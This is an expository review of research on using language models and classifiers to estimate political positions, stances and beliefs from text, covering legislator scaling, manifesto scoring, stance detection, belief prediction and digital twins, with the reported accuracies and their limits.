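The resulting scale correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, and repeated runs gave almost identical results. The scale put Sanders at the far left, where political activists in a survey had also placed him. O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 score all the senators from an earlier Senate in a single answer instead of comparing them in pairs. They repeated this with the names in different orders, put the scores from each run on a common scale and averaged them. The averages correlated at 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE.

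Researchers can also compare texts in pairs. *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (2023) uses this method to rank tweets by how much aversion to a party they express. Because 1,000 texts make 499,500 pairs, researchers usually compare each text with only a random selection of the others. Denney and DiGiuseppe estimate that even this takes about 20 times as many requests as rating each text once.

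### Summarising before scoring

Benoit and colleagues designed a protocol for long documents, in which a party may cover an issue in only a sentence or two. They applied it to 235 party manifestos in 21 languages and looked at six issues: the economy, social policy, immigration, European integration, the environment and decentralisation.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each read every manifesto and wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words on each issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or returned "NA" if a summary contained no position. The prompt described each of the seven points in words, which worked better than an 11-point scale with descriptions only at the ends. The researchers ran the scoring once without examples and once with three examples per issue. They then averaged the scores, up to 18 for each party on each issue, to get the party's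 position.

For most issues, these positions correlated with the averages from surveys of political experts at between 0.87 and 0.92. To see how high a correlation was reasonable to expect, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split the experts in an earlier survey into two random groups and compared the groups' averages. These typically correlated at around 0.90, so the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Three other models with freely downloadable weights gave nearly the same positions.

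The protocol did much worse on decentralisation. Experts placed the parties across the whole scale, but almost no manifesto openly opposed decentralisation, and the models could only measure what the parties chose to publish. Private individuals also leave out opinions they expect to be unpopular, and no text-scaling method can recover a view that nothing in the text reflects.

The summaries sometimes contained guesses. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer the party's position from its general ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often noted only that the issue was missing. Parties combine positions in fairly predictable ways, so GPT-4o's guesses may often be right, but the same reasoning would fail for a voter like Ruth.

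### Why scores bunch at certain numbers

When researchers ask a model for a number, some numbers come up far too often. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models rate texts from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of a set of campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On a scale from 0 to 100, models tend to give multiples of 5 and 10. This may be partly because those numbers are more common in training text. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears roughly five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent. This bunching matters little for separating the left from the right, but it makes people with similar views impossible to rank.

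Averaging over many texts smooths the scores somewhat. Another remedy uses the probability the model assigns to every number on the scale, instead of only the most probable one. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the score is

6 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 = 6.7

where the plain answer would have been 6. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores, and that probability-weighted scores were better still. Small models that they trained on as few as 1,000 human-labelled pairs matched or beat the larger models working from prompts.

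Researchers can't always use the probabilities, however. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, Anthropic doesn't reveal any, and OpenAI reveals them for at most the five most probable options with GPT-6 Luna, and for none when the model reasons before answering. When Luna compared pairs of political parties, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. When probabilities are this extreme, the weighted score is almost the same as the plain one.

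### What the high correlations reflect

Much of the correlation in studies of Congress comes from the gap between the parties, as with the ten invented people in the first section. The correlation between Wu and colleagues' scale and DW-NOMINATE was 0.967 among all senators, but 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein's correlation was 0.97 overall, but 0.83 within one party and 0.72 within the other. For single tweets, Le Mens and Gallego's correlation with human ratings was 0.90 overall, but 0.69 for Democrats' tweets and 0.68 for Republicans'.

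A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the party gap can contribute. Suppose Democratic senators average −0.45 and Republican senators 0.45, in equal numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party. A program that knew only each senator's party, and gave everyone in a party the same score, would have a correlation of

0.45 ÷ √(0.45² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.95

Suppose voters have the same party averages as the senators but vary much more within each party, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The same program's correlation drops to 0.60, though it has as much information about each person as before. A method with a correlation of 0.95 on senators may therefore provide no information beyond their party.

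Errors in the benchmark account for some of the drop within parties. Meisels and colleagues point out that established measures of politicians' positions, based on votes, donations or campaign text, also agree only weakly with one another within a party. A language model's estimates therefore can't agree closely with all of them.

The models may also have recognised the people they were placing. Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT no text by the senators, so their result measures what it had learned about famous people. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) did the same with the names of 123 US federal agencies, and the scales correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a survey of federal executives. Denney and DiGiuseppe had GPT-6 Luna place European parties from their names alone, and its placements had an average correlation of 0.844 with expert ratings.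 They warn that the ratings were public before the model's training and that it may partly have recalled them.

Wu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT did more than repeat DW-NOMINATE. For example, it placed the Democrat Joe Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, whereas DW-NOMINATE has no overlap between the parties. This is good evidence that the model combined many sources, such as news reports and speeches. It would not have news reports to draw on when judging the politics of a private person.

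Tests that use text depend less on recognition, though they don't always exclude it. Le Mens and Gallego didn't name the senators in their prompts, but some of the models may have seen the senators' tweets in training, with the names attached. Their test of GPT-4 on later tweets avoids this problem. Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again, and the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. But fewer than half of the summaries had contained a name, and models had written them from manifestos that still included the names. The test therefore rules out an effect of names on the scoring, but not on the summaries.

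O'Hagan and Schein also used fictional people, whom no model could recognise. In one set of 24 scenes, a student mentions a new community garden at dinner and a parent reacts with annoyance. One father says that he goes to work every day "and this is what I see". One mother objects that people who used to sleep on the lot now can't, because someone wanted to grow tomatoes. GPT-4 placed such parents on a left–right scale much as the researchers would have, although no word in the scenes was political. Fictional parents have no actual politics to check these placements against, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 shares the researchers' sense of what sounds conservative, but not that either is right.

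### Private individuals

To learn whether these methods work on ordinary people, researchers would have to scale people's own writing and compare the results with where they place themselves. None of the studies above did this, and published examples are hard to find. The test by Alizadeh and colleagues used survey respondents, but it had only three categories and started from account names.

The closest studies scale ordinary people's writing for something other than ideology. Denney and DiGiuseppe reused 1,402 Americans' explanations of how interest rates are set, which earlier researchers had ranked by economic knowledge. On 243 pairs that human judges had also compared, GPT-6 Luna had an F1 score of 0.817 and GPT-4o 0.828. Licht and colleagues used 334 survey answers about immigration, which trained workers had compared for how much fear they expressed. The human comparisons produced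 a symmetric distribution with two peaks, which none of the models' plain scores reproduced. Models can rank short texts by ordinary people with some success, but both studies tested them against readers' judgments of the text and not against what the writers reported about themselves.

Self-placement would also be a hard benchmark for a program to match. Ibrahim and colleagues computed people's positions on social issues from their survey answers and compared them with where the same people placed themselves between left and right. The correlation was 0.51 in the United States, 0.37 in France and −0.13 in Slovakia. Errors in both measures make these figures lower than the true agreement, but a program that reproduced the American issue scale exactly would still correlate at only 0.51 with self-placement. If its scores correlated at 0.7 with the issue scale and were related to self-placement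 only through that scale, their correlation with self-placement would be about 0.36. A program could do better when people describe themselves in their writing, for example as "a lifelong conservative". Because a program could correlate poorly with self-placement and still judge people's views on the issues correctly, a study would need to ask people about both.

*Semantic Scaling* (2024) proposes a method that could suit private citizens better than averaging scores. A language model classifies what each document expresses, which turns a person's writing into something like a set of survey answers. A statistical model then estimates an ideal point from those answers, much as it would from votes. The proposal is based partly on the observation that nearly all citizens express their beliefs publicly. Many do so on only a few issues, though, so the model would have few answers to work with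 for someone who posts mainly about football and cooking.

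## Detecting stated views and predicting unstated ones

To turn a person's posts into something like a set of survey answers, a program must identify the opinions the person states and guess the ones they leave out. Researchers call the first task stance detection and the second stance prediction.

In stance detection, a program receives a text and a target and labels the text "favour", "against" or "neutral". The target can be a whole claim, such as "the death penalty deters murder". Neutral texts include those that discuss the target without taking a side and those unrelated to it.

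Stance differs from sentiment, which is whether a text sounds positive or negative, as these invented posts illustrate:

| Text | Sentiment | Target | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Furious that the Senate killed the background check bill." | Negative | Background checks | Favour |
| "What a relief, the carbon tax is finally dead." | Positive | Carbon tax | Against |
| "Harris wiped the floor with Trump tonight!" | Positive | Kamala Harris | Favour |
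| "Harris wiped the floor with Trump tonight!" | Positive | Donald Trump | Against |

According to *Stay Tuned*, researchers estimate stance with word lists that give each word a positive or negative value, with classifiers trained on labelled texts, or with generative models that follow an instruction. A word list would get every row but the third wrong, because it ignores the target. Generative models can take the target into account, but *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that their labels were more skewed on texts with a positive or negative tone.

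### What misleads a program

Sarcasm reverses the apparent meaning of a text. "Great, another tax cut for billionaires, just what my town needed" sounds approving, but the writer opposes the tax cut. Quotation puts the other side's words into the writer's post, as in "'Nobody wants to take your guns.' Heard that one before." A program can't determine the stance of a reply such as "Exactly, and about time too" without the message it answers.

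A different problem arises when people argue a side they were assigned. Suppose Ruth, the Democrat from the first section who opposes new gun restrictions, helps her daughter prepare for a school debate and posts the daughter's speech in favour of stricter gun laws. A program that labels the speech "favour" classifies the text correctly but gets Ruth's own view wrong. Lawyers, speechwriters and students often produce such texts. Better stance detection won't fix this, because the text may contain no sign that the writer disagrees with it.

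Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, measured how much indirectness matters. They had a language model score each pair of text and target from 0 to 4 on seven sources of difficulty: whether the text names the target, whether it is mainly about the target, how indirectly it expresses the stance, how much background knowledge it requires, how much it depends on a missing conversation, how debatable the label is, and how far tone and stance diverge. They combined the seven scores into an index from 0 to 1:

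index = 0.65 × (mean ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (maximum ÷ 4)

A sarcastic reply that never names its target might score 4 for the unnamed target, 4 for missing context, 3 for indirectness, 3 for misleading tone, and 2, 1 and 1 for the other three difficulties. The mean is 2.57 and the maximum is 4, so the index is about 0.77. The index has a separate term for the maximum because one severe difficulty can make a text unreadable.

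Among texts that took a side, accuracy was 0.755 when the index was below 0.45, 0.605 when it was between 0.45 and 0.70, and 0.323 when it was above 0.70. The models usually classified the most difficult texts as having no stance. GPT-4o did so for 84% of the tweets with an index between 0.7 and 0.8.

Niu and Zhang then tried to improve the results on 187 of the hardest tweets, including some that had no stance. A plain instruction gave 58.3% accuracy. None of the more elaborate methods they tried did better, including asking the model to reflect on its answer (50.8%), letting several copies debate (47.1%) and supplying Wikipedia articles (57.8%). This makes sense if the missing information is the rest of the conversation or something about the author, which neither more reasoning nor an encyclopedia can supply. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably handle sarcasm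 better, but they still can't use the rest of a conversation unless it is provided.

### SemEval-2016 and current scores

The usual form of the task comes from SemEval-2016, one of a series of contests in which research teams test their programs on the same data. Mohammad and colleagues collected tweets and had people label whether each was in favour of one of five targets, against it or neither. The targets were atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. The official score is the average of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against". It leaves out "neither", so a program can't raise its score by giving that answer often. Researchers still organise contests of this kind, such as *StanceEval 2026* (2026) for Arabic.

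Early systems trained and tested on the same few targets. Later benchmarks include targets that don't appear in the training data, which is closer to how someone would use a language model. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models on two such benchmarks. VAST has 3,006 English test items. ZS-CSD has 2,584 from Chinese conversations, where the model must label the last message in light of the earlier ones. The models received definitions of the labels but no examples, and the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The macro F1 scores were:

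| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.781 | 0.736 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.745 | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.740 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.738 | 0.532 |

The four models have similar scores on single English texts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, scored 0.799 after Li and colleagues trained it on labelled VAST examples, slightly better than GPT-5.6. Since a much weaker model can match GPT-5.6 by learning the benchmark's labelling conventions, some of GPT-5.6's "errors" are probably disagreements about which texts count as neutral.

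The models differ much more on the conversations. GPT-5.6 confused favour with against 35 times in 2,584 items, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 101 times. Most of GPT-5.6's errors were about whether a message took a stance at all, and its F1 was 0.587 for neutral but about 0.8 for each of the other labels. It also did better when the target was a noun phrase (0.780) than when it was a full claim (0.707), perhaps because a claim can contain a negation or a condition. So if a good current model labels someone as opposed to a policy, that person probably did not express support for it, but may not have expressed any opinion.

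### Whether a model's own politics affect its labels

Language models tend to give left-leaning answers on political questionnaires, so they might label left-wing and right-wing opinions with different accuracy. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) tested this in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, using GPT-3.5 and seven open models on three datasets. They sorted 4,105 stances into left-leaning and right-leaning groups and compared the models' scores on each.

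Scores differed between left-leaning and right-leaning stances, but which side scored higher depended more on the dataset than on the model. With the same style of prompt, Mistral-7B scored 0.77 on left-leaning stances and 0.47 on right-leaning ones in the SemEval-2016 tweets, but 0.45 on left-leaning stances and 0.85 on right-leaning ones in tweets about the 2016 presidential candidates. A fixed political lean in the model would not produce this reversal.

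The SemEval result has another possible explanation. Ng and colleagues counted support for climate action, Clinton, feminism and legal abortion as left-leaning, and opposition to any of these, or to atheism, as right-leaning. Every left-leaning stance in the dataset was therefore labelled "favour" and every right-leaning one "against". A model that recognises support more easily than opposition would appear to favour the left.

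Models sometimes mislabel strong opinions as neutral. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models with about 7 billion parameters label 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% were against legalisation. Two of the models labelled 43.9% of the tweets as opposed, and the third labelled 27.9%. The opposing tweets they missed were mainly labelled neutral. A researcher who relied on these labels would conclude that opponents were a minority, when they outnumbered supporters by about four to one. Telling the models to be fair and avoid harm made the estimate worse for two of them.

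Models may also label a text according to the views associated with its author's party. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos and varied only the party name. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" appeared with and without a party name after "We". Two OpenAI models and two Meta models labelled each version positive, neutral or negative towards immigration. The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive when it named the Greens than when it named no party, and 17.2 points more likely to label it negative when it named the far-right Freedom Party. Human coders had shown a similar bias in an earlier experiment, but only for these two parties. The models' labels also shifted for the centre-left Social Democrats.

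If a program that builds profiles of people has already labeled Ruth a Democrat and gives the model that label along with her posts, the model will probably classify an ambiguous post about guns as support for gun control, making her profile look more consistent than her views are.

The evidence for a single left-wing or right-wing bias in labelling is weak. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), models classified news articles as left, right or centre. Their errors skewed right on elections, mostly left on race, and in neither direction on abortion. The models in these tests are mostly small or old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Anyone using a newer model would still have to check its errors on each topic, because a model that is unbiased on one topic may be biased on another.

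### Predicting a stance from other posts

Stance prediction infers a person's view of a target, such as a politician or a policy, from texts that don't mention it. In *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024) used tweets that 1,000 people posted between April and December 2020. Each person had tweeted at least twice about each of three targets: Donald Trump, wearing masks against COVID-19, and racial equality. Earlier researchers had used the hashtags in these tweets to label each person as a supporter or an opponent of each target.

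Loh and colleagues withheld those tweets. For each of 500 test users, they gave GPT-4o 50 other tweets that contained none of the keywords for the three targets, and asked it to make an educated guess. It could answer only "Support" or "Against".

| Target | Supporters | Opponents | Balanced accuracy | Supporters identified | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 121 | 379 | 0.850 | about 75% | about 95% |
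| Racial equality | 337 | 163 | 0.749 | about 96% | about 54% |
| Wearing masks | 248 | 252 | 0.680 | about 95% | about 41% |

The last two columns are calculated from the F1 scores and balanced accuracies that Loh and colleagues report. GPT-4o guessed that roughly 385 of the 500 people supported masks, although only half did. When it had little evidence, it seems to have defaulted to the more common or more respectable opinion. Its guesses that someone opposed masks were usually right, but almost two in five of its guesses that someone supported them were wrong.

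GPT-4o did better than classifiers trained on 500 other users. The best of these classifiers reached 0.760 for Trump, 0.709 for racial equality and 0.599 for masks.

All the methods improved with more tweets. GPT-4o needed five tweets about the target for a good result, and 10 or 20 unrelated tweets to reach the same level. If that also holds for masks, GPT-4o did little better on masks even when it could read people's tweets about them, and some of the hashtag labels were probably wrong.

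GPT-4o also did better when given all 50 tweets at once. When it judged each tweet separately and the majority label was used, balanced accuracy for Trump fell from 0.850 to 0.711, because it identified fewer than half of his supporters. It probably labelled many ambiguous tweets as opposing Trump. Requiring fewer "Support" votes to classify someone as a supporter recovered part of the loss.

Loh and colleagues don't know whether more tweets help because each adds a little information or because a larger set is more likely to include a revealing one. In the earlier results on party, a few high-confidence texts produced most of the improvement, which favours the second explanation.

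Some of these "unrelated" tweets are also related to the topic being predicted. The researchers filtered out tweets by keyword rather than by subject, so a complaint that "the republicans" had opened "the biggest can of worms in history" counted as not mentioning Trump. Predicting the writer's view of Trump from that tweet is close to ordinary stance detection. Predicting views on masks is a better test of whether a model can infer an unstated view, and GPT-4o was much less accurate at it.

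### From a stated view to an unstated one

Bayes' rule shows how far one known view should change a guess about another. Suppose a program knows that someone in this test set supports Trump and wants the chance that the person opposes masks. Of the 500 people, 252 opposed masks, so the chance before any evidence is 0.504. Loh and colleagues don't report how the two views overlapped, so suppose that 40% of mask opponents supported Trump and that 8% of mask supporters did. Together these invented figures make 24% of the sample Trump supporters, which matches the real share. Then

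P(opposes masks | supports Trump) = (0.40 × 0.504) ÷ (0.40 × 0.504 + 0.08 × 0.496) = 0.2016 ÷ 0.2413 ≈ 0.84

For someone who opposes Trump, the same calculation gives about 0.40. A program that predicted views on masks only from views on Trump would therefore identify 40% of mask opponents and 92% of mask supporters. GPT-4o's figures are close, at 41% and 95%. The match proves nothing, because two of the inputs are invented, but GPT-4o's errors are the kind we would expect if it first inferred people's politics and then used that to predict their views on masks.

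A further view improves a prediction only as much as it adds to the information the program already has. Suppose a program gives a Trump supporter an 84% probability of opposing masks, or odds of about 5 to 1, and then detects that the person also supports gun rights. Most Trump supporters favour gun rights whatever they think of masks. If 90% of the Trump supporters who oppose masks favour gun rights, and 80% of those who accept masks do, the odds should be multiplied by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, which raises the probability only to about 85%. A program that treats each political opinion as independent evidence will produce estimates that are far too confident. If support for gun rights is three times as common among mask opponents as among mask supporters in the whole population, such a program would multiply the odds by three, to about 15 to 1, and give a probability of 94%.

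### Predicting thousands of different beliefs

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tried to predict a much wider range of beliefs. They used Debate.org, where members could also vote on other people's debates, and turned each vote into a statement such as "I disagree with the following: Climate change is a hoax". They kept the 5,775 people with at least five statements. The oldest 80% of each person's statements served as known beliefs, and the models had to predict the rest, 26,852 in total. To prevent easy matches, they removed known beliefs that closely resembled one to be predicted.

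Nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted each belief under four conditions: with no information about the person, with the person's profile, with the person's earlier beliefs, and with both. These are the mean macro F1 scores for all the beliefs and for three of the site's 23 categories:

| Category | No information | Profile | Earlier beliefs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.505 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.578 |
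| Politics | 0.501 | 0.575 | 0.568 | 0.585 |
| Religion | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.657 |
| Sports | 0.464 | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.518 |

The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 0.635 with both kinds of information. A majority vote of all nine models reached 0.617.

On politics, adding earlier beliefs raised the score by only one point when the models already had the profile. Malone and colleagues conclude that political beliefs are closely tied to social identity, while tastes in sport depend more on personal experience. However, the profile included the person's declared political ideology and religion as well as demographic facts such as age and income. A label like "Libertarian" already summarises many of a person's political views, so a list of those views mostly repeats it, as with gun rights in the example above. We can't tell from the experiment how well the models would have done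 with only age, sex, education and income.

The earlier beliefs were also mostly irrelevant to any particular political proposition. The average person had 16, on subjects from God to superhero films. Longer lists did not consistently improve predictions, and most models did worse with more than 50 beliefs.

Making better use of ideology may not have improved the predictions much, because belief constraint is weak. By the first section's estimate, even a citizen's exact ideological position correctly predicts their side of a policy question only about 62% of the time. The nine models' majority vote scored 0.630 on politics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Debate.org members may hold more consistent views than the average citizen, but small models given a person's declared ideology seem to have achieved most of the accuracy possible from ideology alone.

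### Why one study looks so much better than the other

Much of the difference between Loh and colleagues' 0.850 for Trump and Malone and colleagues' 0.578 for Debate.org propositions comes from what each study predicted. In 2020 an opinion of Trump was nearly the same as a party preference, which GPT-4o could often infer from a person's other tweets. Some Debate.org propositions aren't political, such as the claim that bishops are worth more than knights in chess, and many of the political ones divide people within a party as much as between parties.

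The quality of the labels probably matters too. The users in Loh and colleagues' study had tweeted about every target, and their labels came from hashtags, which people often use to declare a side. On Debate.org, a label might come from one vote on an oddly worded title. Some members surely voted carelessly, and those votes can't be predicted from information about the person.

GPT-4o is also much larger than any of the nine models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.566 when given both kinds of information and the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.615, so size alone can raise the score by several points. A current large model would probably do better on the Debate.org data, but it is hard to guess how much better, because neither study measured how well people can make the same predictions.

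The results are fairly close once we account for differences in what each study predicted. Loh and colleagues' F1 scores for masks average 0.65, slightly above Phi-4's 0.635 across all of Debate.org. Both studies suggest that models do modestly better than guessing when they predict an opinion that isn't a direct proxy for party.

### Belief embeddings

Another approach is to learn which beliefs go together before predicting anything about a particular person. Byunghwee Lee and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which Malone and colleagues built on. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text and can be treated as a point in space. An ordinary embedding puts texts with similar meanings close together, so "I agree that abortion should be legal" and "I disagree that abortion should be legal" end up almost side by side. Lee's team trained a language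 model further on the Debate.org votes, so that beliefs the same people tend to hold moved closer together and beliefs few people combine moved apart.

A simplified version with two dimensions shows how this leads to a prediction. Suppose a person's known beliefs have an average position of (0.6, 0.2). Agreement with some new proposition lies at (0.5, 0.4) and disagreement at (−0.7, −0.1). The distances are

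√(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 and √(1.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.33

so the program predicts agreement. It doesn't need to know why the beliefs go together, and it can place a new proposition from its wording alone, even if nobody has voted on it.

The method can predict beliefs only to the extent that people's beliefs follow regular patterns. If Ruth's known beliefs are a left-leaning view of Medicare and a right-leaning view of guns, their average lies between the two groups, about equally far from both sides of the next question. The model also learned its distances from members of one debating site between 2007 and 2018. Opinions on trade with China or on vaccines may be associated with different beliefs today.

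### Digital twins

Some researchers build what they call a digital twin by giving a model far more information about each person and asking it to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues (2024) based theirs on two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the simulated people matched the real people's answers 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. The raw accuracy is therefore lower than 85%. If people repeat 81% of their own answers, it is about 69%.

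Other studies start from long questionnaires. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. Participants answered some of the questions again in a later wave, and across 17 sets of questions they gave the same answer 81.7% of the time on average.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used this data to predict whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products at a stated price. Given a person's full survey history, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, matched 57.3% of the answers from one wave and 55.8% from the next. The people themselves repeated 85% of their answers. The larger GPT-5.4 did not do reliably better than nano.

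The researchers then replaced the whole history with evidence on two traits: how carefully the person spends and whether they prefer unusual brands. They drew this evidence from seven questions and added rules for when each trait matters. Accuracy rose to 62.3% and 62.6%. So the full history already contained the useful information, but the model could not pick it out from hundreds of irrelevant answers. The same may be true of the long lists of beliefs in Malone and colleagues' study. The model here was predicting shopping decisions, though, and the two traits would be little use for predicting a vote.

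A program could in principle exceed the 85% retest rate, which Deng and colleagues treat as a ceiling. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question according to a settled preference 92% of the time and slips the other 8%. Two of that person's answers to the question would then agree about 85% of the time, because they agree when both reflect the preference or both are slips. A program that always predicted the settled preference would match 92% of the answers. The retest rate is still a useful yardstick, and the twins fall well short of it.

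Political choices have proved hard to simulate from short profiles. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used data from 1,991 Chilean adults who had each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. They gave nine open models each person's demographic details and left-right self-placement, then had the models choose in that person's place. The models matched the person's choice 51% to 57% of the time. On a held-out set of the choices, they matched it 53% to 61% of the time, while always picking the more popular proposal matched it 67.9% of the time.

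Part of the problem was that Fuentes-Jofre and Candia first gave the models each person's self-placement as a number without explaining the scale. With one model, Qwen3-32B, the proposals that divided left from right tended to divide them the opposite way from the real Chileans (a correlation of −0.44). When the researchers added that the ends of the scale meant extreme left and extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41, but agreement with individual people improved by only about four percentage points. A model can therefore reproduce the broad division between left and right while still predicting most individuals' choices badly.

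### Traces of a conspiracy forum

Writing style may also reveal something about a person's beliefs, whatever the subject. In *Among Us*, Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who had commented at least once in r/conspiracy, Reddit's largest conspiracy forum, could be distinguished by their comments elsewhere. They collected about 510 million comments from 22 popular forums on subjects such as food, science and home repairs. For everyone with at least 20 comments in a forum, they computed 110 measures of word use, including the shares of swear words, filler words and words expressing anger, and averaged these over the person's comments there. They then trained a separate classifier for each forum to distinguish r/conspiracy commenters from an equal number of other users.

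Accuracy across the 22 forums ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, with a median of 0.87. Corso and colleagues repeated the test on commenters from two other forums to check whether any group of Reddit users could be recognised as accurately. Accuracy was 0.69 for r/MensRights, a forum about issues affecting men, and 0.60 for r/AskReddit, a general question forum. The differences in style also predated participation in r/conspiracy, since the classifiers could recognise people from comments they had written before they first took part there.

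The style varied between forums. A single classifier for all 22 forums reached only 0.76. In the forums on food, books, music and home repairs, angry language set r/conspiracy users apart. In forums such as r/science and r/news, words about thinking and reasoning were more informative.

None of this establishes that the classifiers detected belief in conspiracy theories. A person counted as a member after one comment, even if they had come to argue. If the classifiers had detected belief, we would expect them to do better on people who had commented there more than 100 times than on people who had commented once, but accuracy was about the same. They may instead have detected a combative or talkative way of writing common among people on either side of such discussions.

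The equal groups also make the result look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose one in twenty users of a cooking forum has commented in r/conspiracy, and a classifier correctly identifies 87% of those who have and 87% of those who haven't. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 435 of the 500 who had commented there and 1,235 of the 9,500 who had not. About three out of four people it flagged would never have commented in r/conspiracy.

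## Whose politics are misread

Most tests of political inference use people who have already shown their political leanings. The Debate.org members in the earlier tests had chosen to list a party, and the Reddit users had won approval in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to reveal their politics, so the results may not hold for everyone else.

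Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, measured how much this matters by comparing two groups of American Twitter users. One consisted of 13,651 overt partisans, who followed four well-known liberal politicians and none of four conservative ones, or the reverse. The other consisted of 3,938 people who took a paid survey, placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "very conservative" to "very liberal", and gave their Twitter names. The researchers downloaded up to 3,200 tweets per person and trained simple classifiers to tell conservatives from liberals, using either 500 clusters of related words or only words about politics. The AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance, were:

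| People compared | Word clusters | Political words |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of conservative or liberal politicians | 0.891 | 0.972 |
| Very conservative and very liberal respondents | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Conservative and liberal respondents | 0.662 | 0.679 |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal respondents | 0.581 | 0.590 |

The drop comes mainly from differences in the people being classified, not from the classifiers. A classifier trained on the political words of the very conservative and very liberal respondents scored 0.928 on the politicians' followers but 0.589 on the two moderate groups. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues conclude that the very high accuracies in earlier research resulted from how researchers had chosen their users. They also cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of people clearly state a political preference online.

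### Different kinds of partisan

Even people who openly take a side differ by how they show it. Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022), in *Classification without (Proper) Representation*, collected Reddit comments from 2005 to 2019 and labelled people as conservative or liberal in three ways. Some displayed a political tag, called flair, beside their username, such as "Reagan Republican". Some had written a sentence such as "I only vote Republican". Most had only taken part in one side's political forums.

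These methods produced very different samples. Conservatives made up 74% of the people with flair, 65% of the forum participants and 41% of those who had stated their politics in a comment. The forum participants also commented in a narrower range of subreddits than the others, and their replies were more hostile.

Alkiek and colleagues then trained a classifier on the comments of each group and tested it on all three. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, gave it up to 20 comments per person, and removed the statements that had served as labels. The AUC scores were:

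| Trained on | Tested on flair | Tested on stated politics | Tested on forum participants | Tested on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 0.708 | 0.606 | 0.551 | 0.555 |
| Stated politics | 0.612 | 0.611 | 0.549 | 0.557 |
| Forum participants | 0.671 | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.604 |

The classifier trained on people with flair scored 0.708 on people with flair but was barely better than chance on forum participants, a weakness that a researcher who tested it only on people with flair would miss. The classifier trained on forum participants transferred best, perhaps because it was trained on about 30 times as many people. The scores for everyone are close to those for forum participants, who made up 92% of the data.

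A language model that works from instructions alone avoids part of this problem because it has no training group to overfit to. It would still be more accurate on some groups than on others, and testing it on one group would not reveal this.

Some labels were also wrong or insincere. Alkiek and colleagues found 5,524 people who had declared opposite affiliations within 90 days. They averaged 266 comments a month, compared with 82 for other political users, and the researchers suspect many were provocateurs. In a dataset built from comments rather than people, each would count about three times as much as another political user.

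### People who belong to neither party

A test limited to partisans also leaves out people who belong to neither party, for whom both answers are wrong. Suppose they make up 35% of a population, and a program that must answer "Republican" or "Democrat" correctly labels 80% of partisans. Among 1,000 people, it labels 520 of the 650 partisans correctly and all 350 non-partisans incorrectly, so its overall accuracy is 52%.

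The result depends heavily on who counts as a partisan. If the non-partisans are all of Gallup's independents (45% of adults), the program's accuracy is 44%. If they are only the 10% who lean towards neither party, it is 72%. The second figure is correct only if the program is as accurate on people who lean towards a party as on those who identify with one, which is probably too generous an assumption.

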